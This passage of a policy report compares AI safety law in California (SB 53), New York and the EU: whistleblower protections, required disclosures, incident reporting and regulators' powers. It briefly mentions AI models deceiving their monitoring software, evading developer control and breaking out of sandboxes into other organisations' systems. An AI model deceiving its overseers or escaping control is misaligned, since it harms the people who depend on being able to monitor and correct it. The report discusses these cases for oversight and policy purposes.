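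LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees not covered by SB 53's own protections still have some protection, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of any law, including SB 53. It's unclear whom SB 53 itself covers. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

| Who makes the report | Protection for reporting a breach of SB 53? | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? |
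|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | Yes, under the older law | No |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally no | Generally no |

In the invented example, a lab's model deceives its monitoring software during a routine programming test. If the lab decides that the deception is not a critical safety incident and doesn't report it, any employee with reasonable cause to believe it should have told the state can report that to the Attorney General, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. A contractor who noticed the same deception would probably have no protection under either law.

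Covered employees may also go to a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must give them an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the lab is doing, and report to directors every quarter. LawAI doubts that the channel will always stay anonymous, because a lab could often guess which of a few people had complained.

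The remedies are fairly strong on procedure. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, an employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the lab to stop while the case continues, must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence, and can make a losing lab pay the employee's lawyers. The money is less impressive. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, against up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, and a lab with $500 million in revenue would barely notice it. LawAI expects damages from a lawsuit to deter labs more. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law does not spell out damages or back pay. (Luskin had been the press contact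 for KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm.)

Critics say that lawmakers weakened these protections at the last minute. Early drafts covered every employee, as well as contractors, advisers and board members, much as the governor's expert group had recommended. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the 5 September text, lists the removal of contractors among the recent amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that labs feared for their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to draw them into public disputes. Business groups still thought the final version went too far, arguing that existing law was enough and that people could disagree endlessly about what counts as a substantial danger.

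The law lets covered employees report a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. San Francisco Public Press goes too far in saying that the law mostly protects people only after someone has died or been injured. It seems to confuse this provision with the definition of a covered employee, which relies on a list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident on that list do require actual harm. Criticism of the law's thresholds is stronger. LawAI notes that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths might have no protection, whereas New York's law covers a danger to even one person.

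SB 53 bars labs from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but it doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press. The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. SB 53 does not forbid a promise never to criticise the company in public, so a lab could probably still ask employees for one if it let them report to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a person who gives the same secret to a journalist.

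The European Union goes somewhat further. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool through which people who work with a developer of general-purpose AI can report suspected breaches of the EU AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the Act. They protect contractors, and they protect people who go public if an official report has brought no proper response or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but probably could not rely on the protection, because the rules work through the national laws of EU countries.

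A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is before Congress. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and Luskin says they would need only to act in good faith. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that twenty-two groups have written to the Senate committee in charge to support the bill. By June 2026 that committee had held the bill for more than a year without acting on it. The bill would protect employees who go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, but not those who send a reporter their employer's contracts.

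## California's SB 53: published frameworks and confidential reports

Besides protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 makes labs publish some information and send other information to the state, whether or not an employee complains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 omits two requirements that the news site Mission Local reported were in SB 1047: yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

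### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later rounds of training. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Google DeepMind counts as large because of Google's revenue, but a new lab with rich investors and little revenue could train a very powerful model and have only the lighter duties.

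### What a lab must publish

A large developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. The text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The lab has to describe how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it reviews those precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade the people overseeing it. The remaining subjects are technical standards, internal governance and the lab's rules for revising the framework.

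SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the precautions in a lab's framework, so a lab that honestly described weak precautions and followed them would comply. Breaking its own framework is a violation, which gives a lab a reason to promise less. A lab must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can relax a rule before disclosing the change.

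A lab must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report covers only the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

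Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A lab that lets only its own staff use its most powerful model therefore never has to publish a transparency report on it.

### What only the state receives

Every three months, a large developer must send the governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them.

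Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and must state whether the lab was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

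### Which dangers and incidents count

All these duties depend on what the law means by catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

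1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law makes four exceptions. A risk does not count if it comes from information already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law covers). A risk from lawful federal government activity does not count either. A risk of harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

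A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

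These definitions leave out a lot. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the lab to tell anyone. A model that escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage would probably also fall outside the definition if it injured nobody and deceived nobody at the lab. The committee notes that lawmakers narrowed several categories late in the process to incidents that had caused harm.

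The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the published frameworks must cover. A lab does not have to mention discrimination, the copying of books or the harms families allege in lawsuits against OpenAI, because those do not involve 50 people in one incident.

### What stays secret

A lab may redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. No official has to approve the redactions, but the lab must keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could ask for the missing passages in an investigation and the lab could not claim to have discarded them.

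The legislature exempted the confidential reports from public-records requests because, according to the text AGORA reproduces, publishing them might endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but they aren't required to share them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose that they lost people's data.

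Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must be anonymous and aggregated, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. So few companies train frontier models that almost any detail could identify one. If the office received only one or two reports, readers might therefore learn little beyond the number. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that labs had few incidents or that they read the definition of an incident narrowly.

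### False statements and fines

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the documents the law requires. Labs previously risked much less by exaggerating their safety work in those interviews and posts.

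Some people think the ban will make labs say less, but the heads of the big labs have kept talking about catastrophe since the law took effect. Anthropic even did so in its prospectus, where a false statement could cost it far more than under SB 53. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, one reader argued that companies would be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law makes labs publish their risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. The first reader answered, correctly, that nothing makes them talk on podcasts.

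The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a lab would probably worry less about the fine than about the lawsuit, in which the state could demand internal documents. The law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although the attorney general might be able to sue them under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

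### The first year

Several labs already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, and the law made such promises enforceable. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. The first public accusation of a violation, concerning OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, came within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model against deception, sabotage of safety research and concealment of its abilities, and OpenAI appeared not to have added them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident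 it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The Midas Project was not satisfied. It pointed out that OpenAI relied on substitute tests because it had, by its own admission, no definitive way to measure that kind of independence, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working alone. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

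OpenAI may be right about what it had meant, but it explained this in the system card released with the model, too late to influence the release. The good-faith exemption may not help OpenAI much, because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with the power to settle the matter was looking into it. Still, the Midas Project was able to make its case without a leak or inside source, by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published.

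Labs can also weaken their promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows such changes if the lab publishes them with its reasons, which gives critics something to cite but doesn't restore the commitment.

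Much less is known about the confidential reports. On 10 August 2026 two committees of the California Assembly questioned staff from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which had examined the bill a year earlier. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She gave no example of a company failing to comply, so her remark is better evidence of how little legislators could see than of wrongdoing.

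Bauer-Kahan also complained of "gaping holes", because a serious cyberattack might do less than $1 billion in damage. She conflated two definitions, since a loss of control becomes reportable if it injures even one person. But she was right about attacks that cause only financial damage. The state had decided that the summer's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, fell below the reporting threshold.

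The company witnesses were technical staff and did not say whether their employers were complying. Kyla Guru of Anthropic questioned the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, saying that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model and that weaker models were now doing dangerous things too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

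### How much "trust but verify" verifies

Supporters describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener's office also used it when he expanded the bill in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They therefore favour a law that produces evidence. The state trusts labs to design their own precautions, because labs have most of the technical knowledge, but it requires them to disclose what they do, and public bodies then check their claims.

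This is a good argument for disclosure as a first step. A duty to describe one's precautions goes out of date less easily than a detailed safety rule, which, if written in 2024, might have missed the dangers of 2026. Some of the people behind the Carnegie report have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. They are well placed to understand the law, but some now work for the companies it covers.

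The objection to SB 53 is that California relies on what labs disclose and does little to verify it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". On a four-level scale, the analysis rates the law "partial" on three principles, including transparency and security, and "vague" on five, including safety and accountability. The law gets no credit for explaining how models reach their answers or for its treatment of training data. These scores are harsh, since SB 53 was never meant to cover some of these subjects (California has a separate law on training data), but the objection about verification doesn't depend on them.

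SB 53 does not expressly let the Office of Emergency Services test a model, visit a lab or demand the data behind a summary. A lab has to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can truthfully answer that they took no part. The bill once required independent audits from 2030, which would have verified much of what labs report, but lawmakers removed them to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Employees, watchdogs who read closely, and the attorney general, who can sue, might still catch a lab in a false statement.

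Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They want California to build up independent evaluation and ensure that enough serious incidents are reported to the state. Newsom has since signed two laws that could help, which his office lists in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026 his office also recommended making outside verification mandatory, which would fill most of the gaps in SB 53. OpenAI has also changed its position and now wants the law to cover models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

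### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act will require more in some respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A lab will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, so officials in New York may hear of it well before those in California, though the faster deadline doesn't by itself inform the public. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish a report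 every year. The public could learn more from these reports than from California's anonymous totals, depending on how much the office includes.

Congress could override all of these laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested in October that matching laws in California and New York could help both withstand pre-emption. Labs often complain that they would have to follow 50 different sets of rules, but this complaint is less convincing if the rules are nearly the same. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

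The federal government has other ways to limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal body, which could matter for military work. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A lab that chose to follow the federal standard would then satisfy California's rule, even if that standard did not require the lab to send California anything.

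## The EU AI Act: what the regulator sees and what the public sees

California's Office of Emergency Services has to take much of what a lab reports on trust. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a lab's documents and test its models under the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company placing a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can therefore learn far more about them than Californian officials can. The public learns much less than the AI Office, and on safety it may learn less than California requires labs to publish.

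### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as the risk of the most capable models causing large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than that of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

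Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations. Unlike California, the EU applies its heavier duties regardless of a company's revenue.

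*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the threshold covered about 33 models in July 2025, although the people who drafted the EU's detailed rules had meant to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. One company often has several models, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But the number of models covered will keep growing as training gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it can do without a new law.

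### Who gets to read what

Article 53 sets duties for all general-purpose models, and Articles 52 and 55 add further duties for models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice turns these duties into detailed commitments and measures.

| Reader | What they receive | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on request | Technical documentation on training, testing and results | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI; code, transparency chapter, Measure 1.2 |
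| AI Office, without asking | Notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold | Article 52 |
| AI Office, without asking | The lab's safety and security framework, unredacted | Code, safety chapter, Measures 1.1 and 1.4 |
| AI Office, without asking | A safety and security report on each model with systemic risk | Code, safety chapter, Commitment 7 |
| AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Reports of serious incidents | Article 55; code, safety chapter, Commitment 9 |
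| Companies that build the model into their products | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII; code, transparency chapter, Measure 1.2 |
| Everyone | A summary of the training data | Article 53(1)(d) |
| Everyone, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries of the framework and model reports | Code, safety chapter, Measure 10.2 |

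*Article 53* also requires labs to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but not to publish it. The code of practice only encourages them to publish a summary. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or give information to business customers, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The training-data summary is therefore the only document about a model that every developer must publish. The AI Office's template requires a lab to name the large public datasets it used, list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, and say whether it also trained on licensed data, its users' data or text generated by other models. The lab does not have to list individual works, so a novelist could learn that it had copied pages from a particular website but not whether it had copied a particular novel. In Anthropic's case,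 it took a lawsuit to find that out. Models released before 2 August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

Business customers can ask the lab for the further detail they need to build their own products safely and legally. Under the code, the lab should normally provide it within 14 days, but it can withhold trade secrets and does not have to give them its safety report.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A lab must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. California's SB 53 would not require a report of stolen weights if nobody was hurt. But Latham & Watkins complain that the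 code's reporting criteria are unclear, so a lab has some room to decide that an incident does not count.

### What a model report contains

The safety and security model report resembles the system cards that labs publish, but its reader is the AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the commitment, which requires a lab to write the report before it puts the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out five subjects:

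1. The model itself: its design, how the lab trained it, what it can do, how it tends to behave, and how the lab expects people to use it.
2. Why the lab thinks the risks are acceptable, with its margin for error, and what would make that judgement wrong.
3. How the lab identified and analysed the risks, its test results, and the precautions it took.
4. Any reports by outside evaluators or security reviewers. A lab that used no outside evaluator has to explain why.
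5. Developments that change the wider risk, such as a new training method that makes models more capable.

The lab's reasons for accepting the risk are probably the most useful part of the report. If a lab writes that a model is safe because it cannot work alone for more than an hour, and the model later works alone for a day, the AI Office can point out that the lab's own justification has failed. The lab must update the report once it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. Labs must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

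### One release, from notice to publication

Suppose a lab that has signed the Code of Practice decides on 1 February to train a model that will pass 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so by 15 February, possibly before training has begun. The lab then has four weeks to settle its safety framework, which must also be ready at least two weeks before the model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office gets the framework's full text within five business days.

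During training, the lab runs quick tests at points it has set in advance. Before release, it must do a full risk assessment and conclude that the risks are acceptable. It must normally send the AI Office the model report by the day of release, but the code lets a lab acting in good faith send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Millions of people may already be using the model by then. The lab can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to read or approve the report.

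The public gets the training-data summary by 1 June. Whether it also gets a summary of the safety report depends on whether publication is "necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, which the lab decides first. The lab can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a safety summary if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. California requires a large lab releasing the same model there to publish summaries of its risk assessments, with no test of necessity. Europeans may therefore learn more about a model's risks from what the lab publishes under California law.

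### Who signed the code

Independent experts wrote the code in eleven months, with comments from more than a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 53 a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Soder and Prović expect such companies to face closer scrutiny. Signing does not prove compliance. According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Office will take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

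Most of the big developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google warned as it signed that the rules could slow European AI and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

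Meta had a point, because the code is much more specific than the Act. For example, it requires labs to give outside evaluators free access to their models. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies, also thought that some of the code's requirements might conflict with how labs already work. xAI's complaint about copyright is weaker, because the drafters had already dropped the most disputed idea, an explicit reference to following EU copyright law wherever a lab trains its models.

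The public learns less when a company refuses to sign the code, because the duty to publish safety summaries is in the code but not in the Act. Meta still has to assess the risks of its largest models and answer the AI Office's questions, but EU law requires it to publish only the training-data summary.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties in their first year. That grace period ended on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Under Article 93, it can make a lab reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took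 in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that alone is about $1 billion, while California can fine the company $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluating models. Under it, officials can ask for source code, weights and the machines that host the model, and for every level of access that the lab's own employees have. They can also require the lab to switch off any logging that would record their tests, which makes it harder for the lab to see the test questions and prepare the model for them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

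So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The first letters went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty companies received letters. It describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright, aimed particularly at companies that had not published a training-data summary. If that is right, some developers had still not met the Act's main public duty a year after that duty began.

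The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office thought these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed afterwards. Another question concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

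Unnamed people told Bloomberg that formal cases against the two companies could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and competition cases in Brussels often take years.

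### Models that never leave the lab

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the Act largely exempts research. Recital 97, an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are put on the market. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

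That argument seems stronger for a model that is already on sale. Its developer has to manage the model's risks throughout its life, and it would be odd if that duty lapsed whenever an engineer used the model for a test. For a model that nobody outside the lab has used, the exemption looks hard to dispute. Labs that follow the code are supposed to report incidents throughout a model's entire life, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

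Recital 97 also excludes from the Act models that a company uses only for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab might find it harder to claim this exclusion if its unreleased model writes most of the code for its public one. No court has ruled on this, and the answer matters because outsiders know least about unreleased models. California requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, but only state officials can read them.

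### Official secrecy and the right to ask

Officials who receive a lab's documents generally cannot pass them on. Their duty of confidentiality, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. It also binds outside experts who test models for the Commission. Officials may still issue warnings and share information with other authorities, and the article makes an exception where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

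A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives every EU citizen and resident the right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. Nobody has a similar right to request the confidential reports that labs send to California.

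The exceptions are broad, though. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, even if there is a strong public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission should release the rest. It usually consults the company first, so a lab could argue against releasing its own report.

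A journalist who requested OpenAI's answers today would almost certainly fail, because the Commission is still deciding whether to open a case. The result is harder to predict after a case ends. EU courts let the Commission presume that its files on mergers and cartels are confidential, without examining each document, and it will probably want the same for AI. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply such a presumption to clinical study reports, and let the European Medicines Agency release one that the drug company PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret. A model report is arguably closer to a clinical study report than to a cartel file, since a company routinely submits it to show that its product is safe.

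Anyone requesting a file also has to do so before officials delete it. Article 78 requires officials to ask only for data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. This protects labs if hackers break into the Commission's computers.

The company under investigation has better access to the Commission's file than any other outsider. Once it receives preliminary findings, it can see the documents those findings mention. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the whole file unredacted if they promise not to show it to the company, much like the "attorneys' eyes only" rule in Musk's lawsuit.

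### Can an informed regulator replace an informed public?

There are good reasons to tell the AI Office a lot and the public only a little. Few citizens could use a model's weights or a thousand pages of test results, but the AI Office can hire people who can, and order a lab to fix the problems they find. Labs may also be more honest if their reports are secret. If anyone could read a model report, the lab's lawyers would probably edit it as carefully as Anthropic's lawyers edited its prospectus, and the AI Office would learn less.

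This works only if the AI Office can tell whether a report is true. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Soder and Prović had similar doubts about the AI Office's expertise before the powers took effect. Without enough engineers, the AI Office could make little use of its right to inspect a model's weights.

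The bigger difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell a good regulator from a passive one. In California, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules because OpenAI had published both the rules and an account of what it did. When a model report is confidential, nobody outside the Commission can make that comparison, so no watchdog would catch a contradiction that the AI Office missed.

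The Commission also has reasons unrelated to safety to go easy on American labs. It negotiates trade with the United States, wants Washington to join a global agreement on AI, and does not want European companies to lose access to the best models. It may well resist these pressures, but if it takes no action against a lab, the public cannot know whether the lab complied. Even simple facts can be hard to get. In September, the Commission would not tell a journalist which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

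Some outsiders keep watch over the Commission. The European Parliament can question it, the Ombudsman can investigate how it handled a complaint, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A company that builds on another company's model can complain about that model, and the Commission must let it comment before dropping a case its complaint started. Courts are less help, because the company that appeals is usually the one that was fined, and a lab that wasn't fined has nothing to appeal.

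The European Medicines Agency handles this better than the AI Office. It reads far more about a new drug than it publishes, but it publishes an assessment explaining why it recommended approval or refusal, with commercial secrets removed. The AI Office could do the same for models without publishing any source code. It could start with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, naming those it has evaluated, describing what it asked, and giving its reasons for closing a case.

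## System cards and invited evaluators: disclosure by choice

The AI Office keeps the model reports it receives confidential, but labs publish a similar document themselves, called a system card or model card, which covers a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Labs also invite outside evaluators to test their models or review their conduct. The public gets most of its technical detail about frontier models from these cards and the evaluators' reports, and the lab has a large say in what both contain.

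### Two system cards from September 2026

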